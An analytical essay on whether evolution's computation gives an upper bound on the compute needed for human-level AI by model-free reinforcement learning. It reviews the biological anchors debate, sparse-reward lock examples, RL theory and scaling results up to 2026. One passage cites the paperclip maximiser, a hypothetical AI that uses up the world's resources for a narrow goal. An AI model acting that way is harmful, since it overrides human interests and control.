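In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the biological anchors method but still finds it useful for setting limits on AI timelines. Most critics of the evolution figure have questioned whether it should be used to set such limits.

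### Simulating a world as well as brains

Cotra's estimate counts the computation done by neurons but leaves out the environment they responded to. Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that anyone who reran evolution would have to simulate that environment too, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board. He didn't know how much computation this would add. He suggested the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, as an example of a simple environment, and a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere as an example of a computationally demanding one.

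In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation it would take to run two existing simulations for a billion years. Minecraft would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a simulation of the atmosphere would take at least 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to the 10^41 FLOP for the nervous systems. But a single game of Minecraft can't hold 10^21 worms. If each worm's surroundings took as much computation as one game, simulating the environment would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times as much as the nervous systems.

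The computation required therefore depends on how much simulated environment each animal needs. Suppose 4 × 10^24 FLOP a second goes to simulating the environment, a bit less than half of what goes to the nervous systems. Spread over the Earth's surface, this provides 8 × 10^11 FLOP a second for every ten-metre square, more than Minecraft needs. That's probably plenty for animals the size of a dog. But each worm's share is only 4,000 FLOP a second, less than its nervous system uses, and that has to cover simulating its body, the soil and everything it eats.

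Cotra had considered the computation needed to simulate an environment, and thought the agents would probably still account for most of the total. As far as she knew, game-playing agents used roughly as much computation as the games they played, and much larger agents could play the same games. If agents need others to interact with, those can be copies of a single network. She also thought some abstract mathematical environments might take very little computation to run and still be rich enough to support great intelligence. On this view, matching evolution's computation might mean playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time.

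Go supports this reply, because its board takes almost no computation to simulate, yet an opponent can keep the game challenging for a lifetime. Experiments with many agents are less encouraging. Baker and colleagues didn't expect their hide-and-seek world to produce more than six stages however long it ran, and DeepMind found that larger networks helped its AdA agent less in simpler worlds. A simple game keeps the computation needed near 10^41, but agents may have nothing left to learn from it long before they have used that much.

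Ahuja and Schmidt tried to settle the question by working out the least detailed world that could still produce intelligence, but gave up after about 15 hours. They could leave out most of the oceans, or the long periods when little changed, but they couldn't tell which omissions would matter. Microbes, for instance, influenced the evolution of animals that couldn't see them. Each omission also makes the estimate depend more on guesses about what would have been enough, and less on what evolution did.

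### Counting atoms and sunlight

A more drastic approach is to simulate everything. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that Cotra's bound may be vastly too low. Since natural selection acts on DNA, the post suggests a simulation at the level of molecules, and Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the sum like this:

$$10^{10}\ \text{people} \times 10^{28}\ \text{atoms each} \times 10^{6} \times 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{60}\ \text{FLOP}$$

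The calculation includes a factor of 10^6 for other organisms and the environment, and it allows one FLOP per second for each atom. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor arbitrary and think one FLOP per second is much too low, since atoms interact. They also doubt that every atom in a human body mattered for intelligence.

The proposal is right that neurons aren't the only things that process information. Immune systems do too, and Cotra leaves them out. But 10^60 is the amount of computation needed to copy a planet, and RL researchers aren't trying to reproduce whole organisms. The figure matters for the claim about RL only if intelligence can't evolve without accurate chemistry, and nobody has given a good reason to think it can't.

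Ege Erdil, a researcher whose argument Ahuja and Schmidt describe, starts from energy instead. By Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information at temperature $T$ must use at least

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Erdil takes the Earth's energy budget to be 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, that would pay for about 10^47 erasures. He then makes four reductions:

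- a factor of 100 to 1,000, because one FLOP takes many erasures
- a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, because real systems are far from the theoretical limit
- a factor of 100 to 1,000, because most of the energy does nothing for evolution
- a factor of 100, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin

Erdil settles on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 in a billion years. His ranges would allow anything from 10^43 to 10^46.

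This approach relies on a well-known energy budget and covers all the information processing on Earth, including what happens outside neurons. But it doesn't give how much computation a simulation would need, because a computer may use far more energy to simulate a process, such as a leaf falling, than the process itself uses.

Ahuja and Schmidt prefer a different conversion, which assumes that the average joule reaching the Earth produces no more computation than a joule used by a human. Their upper bound for evolution is 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the whole body's energy consumption and 6 × 10^40 FLOP using only the brain's. Their best guesses are 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37 FLOP, respectively.

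These numbers are hard to reproduce. A human body uses about 100 watts, so if the brain does 10^15 FLOP a second, that is 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of Erdil's energy budget would give 4 × 10^46 FLOP, a million times Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound. A single year would give 4 × 10^37, which is close to their best guess. Unless their spreadsheet reduces the energy further, they may have counted one year instead of a billion. They published the work as an unpolished draft that might contain errors, and it isn't a good reason to lower Cotra's figure.

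### The cost of finding the right design

Evolution also searched for brain designs, and Jennifer Lin, another critic in Ahuja and Schmidt's survey, argues that it searched a much larger space of them than AI researchers do. Brains have complicated networks of connections that run both forwards and backwards, and their structure changes during an animal's life. An ordinary training run adjusts the weights of a network whose structure the designers have fixed, so more training won't help if that structure can't support human-level thought.

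Lin suggests estimating the size of this design space and the computation needed to search it, but gives no number. A budget of 10^41 FLOP could test a trillion different designs at 10^29 FLOP each. Whether that would suffice depends on how rare good designs are, and on whether 10^29 FLOP is enough to detect that one poor design is slightly better than similar ones.

More efficient training could lower the figure. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thinks evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient compared with modern training that Cotra's evolution estimate deserves a weight of 3% instead of 10%. Gradient descent calculates how to adjust every parameter in a network at once, whereas mutations are blind changes. Shulman and Bostrom had found no good way to estimate how much computation this kind of efficiency would save. The selection effect, however, could raise the figure by as much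 as six orders of magnitude.

A reasonable central estimate is that nervous systems performed 10^41 operations over the course of evolution, but this is a rough upper bound on the computation needed to repeat the result. The most worrying correction is for the computation needed to simulate the environment, which could be negligible or enormous.

### A trillion times more computation

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo considered what people could build with a given amount of computation, rather than how much computation human-level AI needs (OOMs are orders of magnitude). In his thought experiment, a "Compute Fairy" makes all computers a trillion times faster in 2016. By 2021, DeepMind has used 10^35 FLOP on AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, instead of the 10^23 it used in reality. Kokotajlo asked whether this world would have transformative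 AI by then.

Kokotajlo describes five projects that such a world might try. Two are close to the claim about RL:

- *OmegaStar* is AlphaStar with a network ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain. It trains on all 30,000 games in an online store, for as long on each as AlphaStar trained on StarCraft. This takes about 10^34 FLOP.
- *Crystal Nights* is simulated evolution. Developers build a planet-sized virtual world with good but imperfect physics and fill it with simple creatures of many kinds, each with a virtual genome that specifies its body and mind. The creatures reproduce and exchange genes, for a billion simulated years if necessary.

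The others are a huge language model that calls copies of itself, a system for automated engineering design, and *Neuromorph*, which scans a brain, fills in the missing details at random, and searches for versions that work.

Cotra estimated that Crystal Nights would need 10^41 FLOP, a million times more than the fairy provides. Kokotajlo thought developers might make up the difference, since evolution was so wasteful. He put the chance that at least one of the projects would lead to transformative AI within five years at 90%, and later lowered it to 80%. Cotra's estimates implied about 50%. Kokotajlo calculated that raising the probability from 50% to 80% would move her forecast from around 2050 to around 2040.

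One critic objected that the descriptions mostly specify how much computation is used and leave readers to imagine an impressive result. That seems right for Crystal Nights. The only reason Kokotajlo gives to think that its world is detailed enough and its creatures flexible enough is that evolution worked once.

Another critic returned to the example of worms. At 1.2 million FLOP a second per neuron, a search through 10,000 simulated worm brains, each running for a day, would take only 3 × 10^17 FLOP. That cost about $3 at the time, yet the critic knew of no convincing simulation of a worm. The critic expected such projects to run into details that nobody can foresee without trying them. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be unusually hard to copy, because the genome can give separate instructions to each of 302 neurons but not to billions, and that copying an animal is harder than producing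 something that does the same job. His reply is fair but limited, and the example is still a reason not to assume that a project will work once it's affordable.

OmegaStar is the closest to existing practice, but it isn't a pure test of learning from reward either. Kokotajlo also has it predict internet text, so some of its abilities would come from humans.

### Do biological quantities matter at all?

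In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He argued that evolution and human researchers follow different paths to intelligence, so the amount of computation evolution used does not necessarily show how much researchers will need. He expected progress to depend on new kinds of algorithm, which would make the estimates irrelevant. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the argument, nobody could have got the abilities of GPT-3 by running ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, on a vast computer.

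Scott Alexander, who reviewed the debate, makes the same point with a comparison. A Victorian scientist might predict the date of the first spaceship by measuring how quickly ships are growing and calculating when one will be as big as the Moon. The size of ships is easy to measure, but spaceflight depends on the invention of the rocket.

According to *Bio Anchors*, a copy of Alexander's review, Yudkowsky thought the right reference point for training was between evolution, which eventually finds something good by chance, and a human childhood, in which an intelligent system learns as much as it can from its experience. He expected new methods to make AI training less like evolution and more like childhood, and so to need less computation.

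Defenders of the estimates answer that progress in algorithms depends partly on available computation. Many ideas behind deep learning are decades old and became useful only when computers were fast enough. Carl Shulman argued that researchers find good algorithms fairly soon after the hardware for them exists. AI research also isn't entirely separate from evolution, since people who design neural networks have borrowed ideas from brains.

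Yudkowsky's argument is a strong objection to forecasts but a weaker one to the upper bound, which would only become looser if some method needed less computation. His ELIZA example also raises a problem for the claim about RL, which he wasn't discussing. How useful a given amount of computation is depends on the algorithm that uses it. Evolution produced humans with 10^41 FLOP, but it doesn't follow that a policy-gradient algorithm could do the same with that much computation, any more than it follows that ELIZA could.

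### The distance from current training runs

Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach 10^41, a training run would need 2 × 10^14 times as much. If the computation in the largest runs grew fivefold every year, this would take

$$\frac{\log(2 \times 10^{14})}{\log 5} \approx 20\ \text{years}$$

The growth rate affects the wait much more than the starting point does. Even if some newer model used ten times as much computation as Grok 4, the wait would be only about a year and a half shorter. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives 3.6 times a year for recent growth in training computation.

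| Growth in the largest training runs | Years from 5 × 10^26 to 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 20 |
| 3.6 times a year | 26 |
| 100 times a decade | 72 |

Neither of the faster rates is likely to last that long, because much of the recent growth came from spending more money. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would stop falling after a millionfold improvement. Even if all that improvement is still to come, spending would have to rise by a factor of 200 million. A run that costs only ten million dollars today would then cost two quadrillion dollars, more than ten times the world's annual output.

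Energy is another limit. A human brain does perhaps 10^15 FLOP a second on 20 watts. Computers as efficient as that would need about 2 × 10^27 joules for 10^41 FLOP, which is 500 years of Erdil's energy budget for the Earth. Computers close to the Landauer limit at room temperature would need 1% to 7% of a single year's budget, if a FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures. So physics doesn't rule out an evolution-sized training run, but it would take a different kind of computer.

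Better algorithms could reduce the computation needed, as they have for language models. Those gains might not carry over to simulated evolution, where much of the computation may go to simulating the physics of the world.

The gap is wider for the experiments closest to what the claim describes. AlphaStar used about 10^23 FLOP, somewhat more than OpenAI Five's updates, and Grok 4 used several thousand times as much as either. If computation grew fivefold each year from AlphaStar's level, it would take 26 years to reach 10^41 FLOP. Predicting either that new abilities would keep appearing or that they would stop therefore means extrapolating a very long way from the results on self-play and autocurricula.

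### What the budget would buy

If a human-sized brain needs 10^15 FLOP a second, 10^41 FLOP is enough for 10^26 seconds of brain activity, or about 5 × 10^16 human lifetimes. That is about 500,000 times the combined experience of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. The same amount of computation could run 10 billion agents, each with a network the size of a human brain, for about 300 million years.

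That figure leaves out the computation needed to update the networks and simulate the world. It also depends on how much computation the brain is assumed to perform. Ahuja and Schmidt cite estimates from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP a second. At the highest estimate, the same total computation would be enough for only about seven billion lifetimes, or roughly one for each person alive when Cotra wrote.

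Nearly all of evolution's computation took place in tiny animals such as worms, and very little of it took place in the last stretch of human evolution. If the ancestors of humans since the split from chimpanzees numbered a million at any time and already had human-sized brains, six million years of their brain activity would come to only 2 × 10^35 FLOP, about two millionths of the total. Training could start with large networks instead, which is an advantage if the computation in worms was mostly wasted. But if it took all those worms to find a brain design that could later grow into a human one, large networks might train for 5 × 10^16 lifetimes without ever finding it.

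### The forecast six years later

Cotra's report put the most likely date for transformative AI at around 2050, and by 2022 she had moved her estimate to 2040. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the original forecast was about twenty years too late, although its general picture held up well. Computation kept growing, and AI systems kept improving with it.

Cotra's main mistake was to underestimate progress in algorithms. She expected "effective" computation, which counts both the amount available and how well researchers can use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, because the amount of computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. She had relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than that,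 but it was faster. She had also warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the predicted date moved to 2030.

Yudkowsky's critique seems partly right. The new kind of algorithm he expected hadn't appeared by early 2026, and progress had been smoother than he predicted. But he also argued that the date would be earlier than Cotra's, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because something better would replace it, and deep learning does seem to be succeeding quickly.

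None of this depended on the evolution estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the estimate based on a human brain working on tasks of hours to days would have barely changed the forecast. The systems that made Cotra's date look late were language models, which learn from human writing and have used about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution. If such systems reach human level at 10^28 or 10^30 FLOP, 10^41 will have been a correct but very loose upper bound, and it will still be unknown whether agents trained from scratch on reward alone could also have reached human level.

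## "Reward is enough" and the limits on learning from reward, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 the DeepMind researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that an agent that maximises reward in a rich enough environment will develop perception, social skills, language and general intelligence along the way. Their argument is close to the claim about evolution, but they didn't say how much experience the agent would need. The same task can take a few minutes to learn or require as much computation as evolution used, depending on when the rewards arrive.

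### What the hypothesis says

TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021) explains the argument with a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do that all year, the squirrel must recognise nuts, reach them, remember where it stored some for the winter, and keep other animals from stealing them. One goal can require many abilities if the world is demanding enough. Silver and colleagues also imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, or build a company.

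In "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues argued that an agent that can keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its total reward will eventually acquire any ability that its environment repeatedly requires. One can accept this and still doubt that any known algorithm can keep improving an agent in this way. They offered no guarantee about how much experience RL agents need, and they said that finding good enough learning methods was still an open problem.

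Sutton made the same distinction in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). He said that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it, and that an agent needs a model of the world to get reward. So the hypothesis doesn't favour model-free algorithms, and an engineer could accept it and still build in a model from the start.

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). He said elsewhere that trial and error might be enough with unlimited time, but so might monkeys at typewriters. He also thought the real problem of general intelligence was to supply what RL has to be given, such as a set of possible actions and a reward. The objection about unlimited time doesn't apply to the claim about evolution, which specifies an amount of computation, so one can at least check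 whether trial and error would be fast enough. The objection about what RL has to be given is harder to avoid, because somebody would have to design the simulated world and the agents' bodies.

Alexander (2021), in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, considers an ability that Silver and colleagues left out, which is designing RL agents. People can do this, so an artificial general intelligence should be able to as well, but it is unclear whether any environment would reward it for doing so. Prehistoric humans didn't get more food by designing algorithms. People can design them now because abilities that evolved for other purposes turned out to be much more general than those purposes seem to require. The hypothesis covers only the abilities that the environment requires, so it doesn't explain this extra generality.

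### One reward or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that reward could produce learning and imitation, but they object to using a single number (a scalar) as the reward. Animals have to balance food, water, safety and company, and a weighted sum of these can exclude the best compromise. Suppose an animal can spend the day in one of three places:

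| Place | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 0 |
| Burrow | 0 | 10 |
| Edge of the forest | 4 | 4 |

An animal that needs at least 3 units each of food and safety can survive only at the edge of the forest, but maximizing a weighted sum of the two will never lead it there. If food has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the field scores $10w$, the burrow scores $10(1-w)$, and the forest edge always scores 4. Whatever $w$ is, either the field or the burrow scores at least 5.

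This does limit weighted sums, but a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. A reward of 1 for surviving the day and 0 for dying is also a single number, and it favours the forest edge. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can express some preferences, such as one that puts safety absolutely first and uses food only to break ties. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for a scalar reward to express them. It isn't clear that human-level intelligence requires goals that fail those conditions.

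Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent given only a total reward has no information to help it adapt when its goals change. If it tracked food and safety separately, it could learn how to get each and switch as soon as one became more important. As with the spoiled food, though, training in which an agent's needs often change can favour a network that tracks them separately.

They conclude from biology that no single reward signal drives an animal's behaviour. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours, and the brain values food more when the animal is hungry. But they agree that evolution, which produced these animals, optimised only for reproductive success. A search guided by one measure can therefore produce agents that balance many goals. The Capture the Flag agents, with their evolved internal rewards, are a small example.

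Vamplew and colleagues allow that RL agents might develop their own internal rewards, but they think it more practical for designers to supply several rewards from the start. They also worry about safety, comparing the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips. The danger is a good reason not to build such an agent, but it doesn't show that building one is impossible.

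### A lock with 80 choices

Rewards that come too rarely are a bigger problem for the claim about evolution. Suppose a lock opens after 80 correct choices in a row between left and right. The agent gets a reward when the lock opens and no sign of progress before then. A random attempt succeeds with probability $1/2^{80}$, so on average the agent needs $2^{80}$ attempts, or about 10^24. At one second per choice, this takes

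$$80 \times 2^{80} \approx 10^{26}\ \text{seconds}$$

which is all of evolution's computation, converted into the activity of a human-sized brain.

Now suppose that the agent also gets a reward after each correct choice. It needs about two tries per choice, so it opens the lock in less than three minutes. In between, rewards might arrive after every $k$ correct choices. If the agent remembers each block of choices that earned a reward and has to guess only the next block, the average total is $80 \times 2^k$ choices:

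| Reward after | Average number of choices | Time at one choice per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every choice | 160 | Under 3 minutes |
| Every 10 choices | 82,000 | 23 hours |
| Every 20 choices | 84 million | 2.7 years |
| Every 40 choices | 9 × 10^13 | 2.8 million years |
| All 80 choices | 10^26 | 3 × 10^18 years |

One extra reward halfway through makes the task a trillion times faster. Extra computation helps far less, because each additional choice roughly doubles the amount needed. With about as much computation as Grok 4 used, the agent could expect to open a lock with 33 choices. The far larger amount that evolution used raises this only to 80. Where the environment gives rewards can therefore matter much more than how much computation the agent has.

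Evolution may never have had to solve a problem like this, since natural selection can reward each small improvement to an eye or a brain. If so, its success doesn't show that the same amount of computation would be enough in a world where rewards are rarer. Competition between learning agents is one source of gradual rewards, because a slightly better player beats a slightly worse one. Someone would still have to find a world in which those rewards continue all the way to human-level intelligence. Some researchers suspect that building one would take most of the engineering effort, or might even be intractable.

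### How much a win or a loss can teach

One can also describe the problem in terms of information. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, the result of an attempt carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \text{bits}$$

A pass-or-fail reward gives the agent at most one bit of information per attempt on average, when it succeeds half the time. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates that this falls to 0.54 bits when the agent succeeds once in eight attempts. For the lock with 80 choices, it's only about 7 × 10^-23 bits per attempt. Over $2^{80}$ attempts this adds up to about 81 bits, slightly more than the 80 needed to write down the combination.

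The updates to the network shrink as well. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) analyzes a form of policy gradient that compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. If every attempt in a group fails, the rewards provide no update. The paper proves that the expected squared size of the update from rewards has an upper limit proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. When the success rate falls from one in two to one in a hundred, this limit becomes about 25 times smaller. The paper is about language models, but the proof applies to any reward that is either 0 or 1.

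With 10^26 seconds to spend, the most that wins and losses could teach depends on how long each one takes:

| Time per result | Maximum information from rewards |
|---|---|
| 80 seconds | 10^24 bits |
| 45 minutes, as in Dota 2 | 4 × 10^22 bits |
| A human lifetime | 5 × 10^16 bits |

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold about 6 × 10^9 bits. A brain has very roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and recording the strength of each one might take around 5 × 10^14 bits. Even with one result per lifetime, the maximum information those results could provide is 8 million times the genome's capacity and 100 times the amount needed to record the synapses. So the information limit doesn't rule out the claim about evolution.

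It isn't strong evidence for the claim either, because the actual amount of information could be far below the maximum. An agent that almost always wins or almost always loses gets little information from each game, and it may learn the same thing from many games. But an agent may need much less information than a genome holds, because many different genomes produce a human and much of the genome has nothing to do with intelligence. Rewards can also carry more than one bit. A score with 1,000 equally likely values carries about 10 bits.

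The calculation also leaves out everything the agent observes. Eighty years is about 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, so a person who received one bit of reward every second would collect far too few bits to set 10^14 synapses. If people do learn close to that much, most of it must come from what they see and hear. A policy-gradient agent's observations also affect how each update changes its weights. But in its simplest form the algorithm never trains the network to predict those observations, so it makes poor use of experience that brings no reward.

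### Exploring instead of guessing

Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, show that a model-free algorithm can learn almost as efficiently as any other in small problems. They measure *regret*, the total reward that an agent misses while learning, compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start. For a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ steps in total, they prove that one version of Q-learning has regret of at most about

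$$\sqrt{H^3 S A T}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. No algorithm, with or without a model, can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$. The two differ by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, which is only 10 for episodes of 100 steps.

How this algorithm explores is crucial. It initially estimates that every action leads to the highest possible return. Each update also adds a bonus, which shrinks as the agent repeats an action in the same state. Rarely tried actions therefore keep high estimates, and the agent keeps returning to them until it has good evidence about what they do.

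Jin and colleagues use their own lock to show what can happen without this. During the first half of an episode, one action keeps the agent in a special state, and any other action removes it for the rest of the episode. If it's still there at the halfway point, it can collect rewards from then on. Ordinary Q-learning that starts with all its values at zero learns nothing until it gets through by luck. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the probability of that is at most $A^{-H/2}$ per episode. For two actions and 160 steps, this is $1/2^{80}$, the same as for the lock with 80 choices.

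The optimistic version needs far fewer steps. It gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in a number of steps proportional to $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With two states, and with $\varepsilon$ set to a tenth of the best return, this formula gives about 7 billion steps, compared with 10^26 for random guessing. The omitted constants could make the true figure considerably larger, but it would still be far below 10^26.

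Exploration helps here because the agent can see whether it is still in the special state. In the lock with 80 choices, the agent gets no such feedback, so no algorithm can do better than avoiding failed combinations, which only halves the average number of attempts.

The guarantee also covers only problems where the agent can keep a separate record for every state. A camera with only 100 black-and-white pixels can produce $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) images, more than 10,000 times the number of seconds in evolution's budget. An agent in a rich world must generalise from situations it has seen to ones it hasn't, and the proof doesn't cover this.

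Theorists get stronger results when the agent can query a simulator for the result of any action in any state. As Jin and colleagues note, the agent then does not need to explore, and model-free methods do almost as well as the best model-based ones. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) extends the theory to a refined policy-gradient algorithm, and it also measures the data needed by the number of queries about transitions. An animal cannot make such queries, because it has to reach a situation before it can find out what happens there.

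### When a model makes an exponential difference

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, showed that model-based methods do vastly better than model-free ones on some problems. In these problems, the state consists of many variables, each of which depends on only a few others. Suppose there are 80 variables with four possible values each, two actions, and 80 steps per episode. If each variable depends on only one variable from the previous step, about 200,000 numbers can describe how the world changes. If each could depend on all 80, the description would require about 7 × 10^52 numbers.

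A learner that knows which variables affect which can learn the rule for each variable separately, even from attempts that earn no reward. Sun and colleagues describe a family of worlds in which a model-based algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows only as a power of the episode length $H$, while model-free algorithms need a number that grows like $2^H$. With far fewer episodes, any model-free algorithm will face some world in the family where it has at least a one-in-three chance of choosing a policy whose return is below the best policy's by more than half the maximum possible return. If an episode has 80 steps of one second each, running $2^{80}$ episodes would again take all the computation that evolution used.

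How much this theorem counts against the claim about evolution depends on its definition of "model-free". A model-free algorithm here uses only the values that a given set of candidate Q-functions or policies assigns to an observation. It can't distinguish two situations with identical values, even if the difference between them would help it understand the world. Sun and colleagues include policy-gradient methods in this definition. They also show that a richer set of candidates may reveal the hidden differences, in which case the theorem's limit no longer applies. A large neural network that reads raw images might be rich enough, but the theorem doesn't settle whether it is.

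The comparison also gives the model-based algorithm a large advantage, since it starts with a set of possible models that includes the true one. The designers of a human-level agent couldn't supply such a set unless they already knew a lot about the world. The theorem also counts episodes rather than arithmetic operations, and planning in these worlds can take an enormous amount of computation even with a perfect model.

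Both results are compatible with the claim about evolution, but they raise different concerns. An agent without a model needs little extra experience if it can visit every situation many times, which is impossible in a rich world. If the agent has to infer hidden structure from rewards, it can need exponentially more experience. A recurrent network might eventually learn to build models of new worlds in its hidden state, which would give it some of the advantages of a model-based learner, but model-free training would first have to produce that ability.

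### Traps and tired networks

A reward can also lead an agent away from the best strategy. Suppose every wrong choice at the lock ends the attempt and gives a reward of 1, while opening the lock gives 1,000. An agent that starts by acting at random will soon find the small reward and choose wrong actions more and more often. Once it picks the correct action only 1% of the time at each step, it opens the lock with probability $0.01^{80}$, or $10^{-160}$. Using more computation to train it further makes success even less likely.

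This is an example of a *local optimum*, a strategy that beats every small variation on itself but not every alternative. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) notes that researchers have sometimes had to redesign rewards to keep agents from getting stuck in one. The hide-and-seek agents that ignored food scattered over a large area may have been similarly stuck. Evolution was partly protected because many populations evolved in different places, and changes in climate or competitors could make a successful strategy fail. Researchers could imitate this, but they would have to divide the computation among the populations and decide how their worlds should change.

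A network may also gradually lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks and found that standard methods became worse at learning new ones. Training for longer does not help, since long training causes the problem. Dohare and colleagues addressed it by repeatedly resetting a small number of little-used units to random values, which restored some of the variety the network had at the start.

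Evolution solves this more crudely, by giving every animal a new brain. Researchers could also start new networks and use the old ones to help train them, as DeepMind did between generations of XLand agents. Loss of plasticity is therefore a weaker objection than the lock. It counts against training one network for the equivalent of 10^26 seconds, but the claim about evolution doesn't require that.

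### Scaling up from scratch

The performance of language models at predicting text improves fairly predictably as computation grows. Finding similar *scaling laws* for RL is harder, because an agent's score may barely change for a long time and then jump when it discovers a new strategy. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Jacob Hilton and colleagues therefore used a measure called *intrinsic performance*, the smallest amount of computation needed to train a network of any size in the same family to reach the agent's score.

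Measured this way, performance followed a power law in both network size and the amount of experience, across a range of environments. Under a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies the other by a fixed factor. The best network size also grew as a power of the available computation. These results help researchers decide how to allocate computation, but they are less useful for predicting whether it will produce new abilities. Intrinsic performance is itself an amount of computation, so it can double while the agent's score hardly changes.

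In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tested how well such laws predict larger training runs. They used an actor-critic algorithm, which learns a policy and a value estimate together, in Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game, both of which generate new levels automatically. Small experiments predicted the performance, best division of resources and best training settings for runs with up to 100 times as much computation. The researchers then used these laws to set a new record on Craftax.

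This is good evidence that training from scratch can be predictable, which critics of RL had reason to doubt. But a factor of 100 covers little of the gap to evolution, which used about 18 orders of magnitude more computation than AlphaStar. Both games also reward agents for many small achievements, so they are much closer to the first row of the lock table than to the last. A law measured in these games can't predict how agents would learn in a world where the next useful skill brings no reward until they have acquired several others.

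Gwern Branwen's *'RL scaling' directory* includes some 2025 papers on why larger runs fail and how to fix them. In *Q-Learning Is Not Yet Scalable*, Seohong Park argues that Q-learning struggles particularly with long tasks, because each estimate depends on the estimate for the next step and errors can build up over many steps. Park and colleagues found that some algorithms stopped improving well short of the best possible performance, even when trained on much more recorded experience. Methods that shortened the effective length of the task did better.

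*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang et al., 2025) reports large gains from networks with up to 1,024 layers, whereas RL researchers had usually used only a few. The simulated robots learned to reach goals without any rewards from the designers. They learned from their own experience which actions lead to which later states, so even an attempt that missed its goal could teach them how to get somewhere else. This gets around the one-bit limit and suggests that some earlier failures to scale were due to the training method. It also departs from learning on reward alone, and the robots still had to come across useful states before they could learn from them.

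*DiscoRL* (Oh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to evolution's two levels of learning. The researchers had an outer process improve the learning rule itself, using the experience of a population of agents in many environments. The resulting rule beat the best hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games and also worked well in environments that weren't used to discover it. So researchers don't have to assume that the whole computation budget would be used to run today's policy-gradient or Q-learning algorithms. But the outer process scored each rule by how much reward its agents collected, so it too needed environments in which some agents did better than others.

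## Whether evolution is a fair comparison for a training run, 2021 to 2026

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human intelligence, but it only partly resembles a training run. The AI alignment researchers Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope argue against using evolution to predict how AI will develop. Their arguments don't refute the claim about model-free RL, but they affect how one should state it. Evolution produced brains that do most of their learning after birth, so its success is better evidence for a search that finds learning algorithms than for training that builds a finished policy.

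### What training would have to share with evolution

A broad textbook definition of reinforcement learning is using observed rewards to learn a good policy. Evolution fits this definition if the policy is a genome that grows into a body and a brain, and the reward is the number of surviving offspring. It's also model-free, since nothing in natural selection predicts what a mutation will do. It explores in a similar way too, because a mutation starts in one animal and spreads only if it helps.

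Others keep evolution in a separate category. Natural selection acts on many genomes at once and affects only how many copies each one leaves. It doesn't calculate how much each gene contributed, whereas a policy-gradient update estimates how each weight should change.

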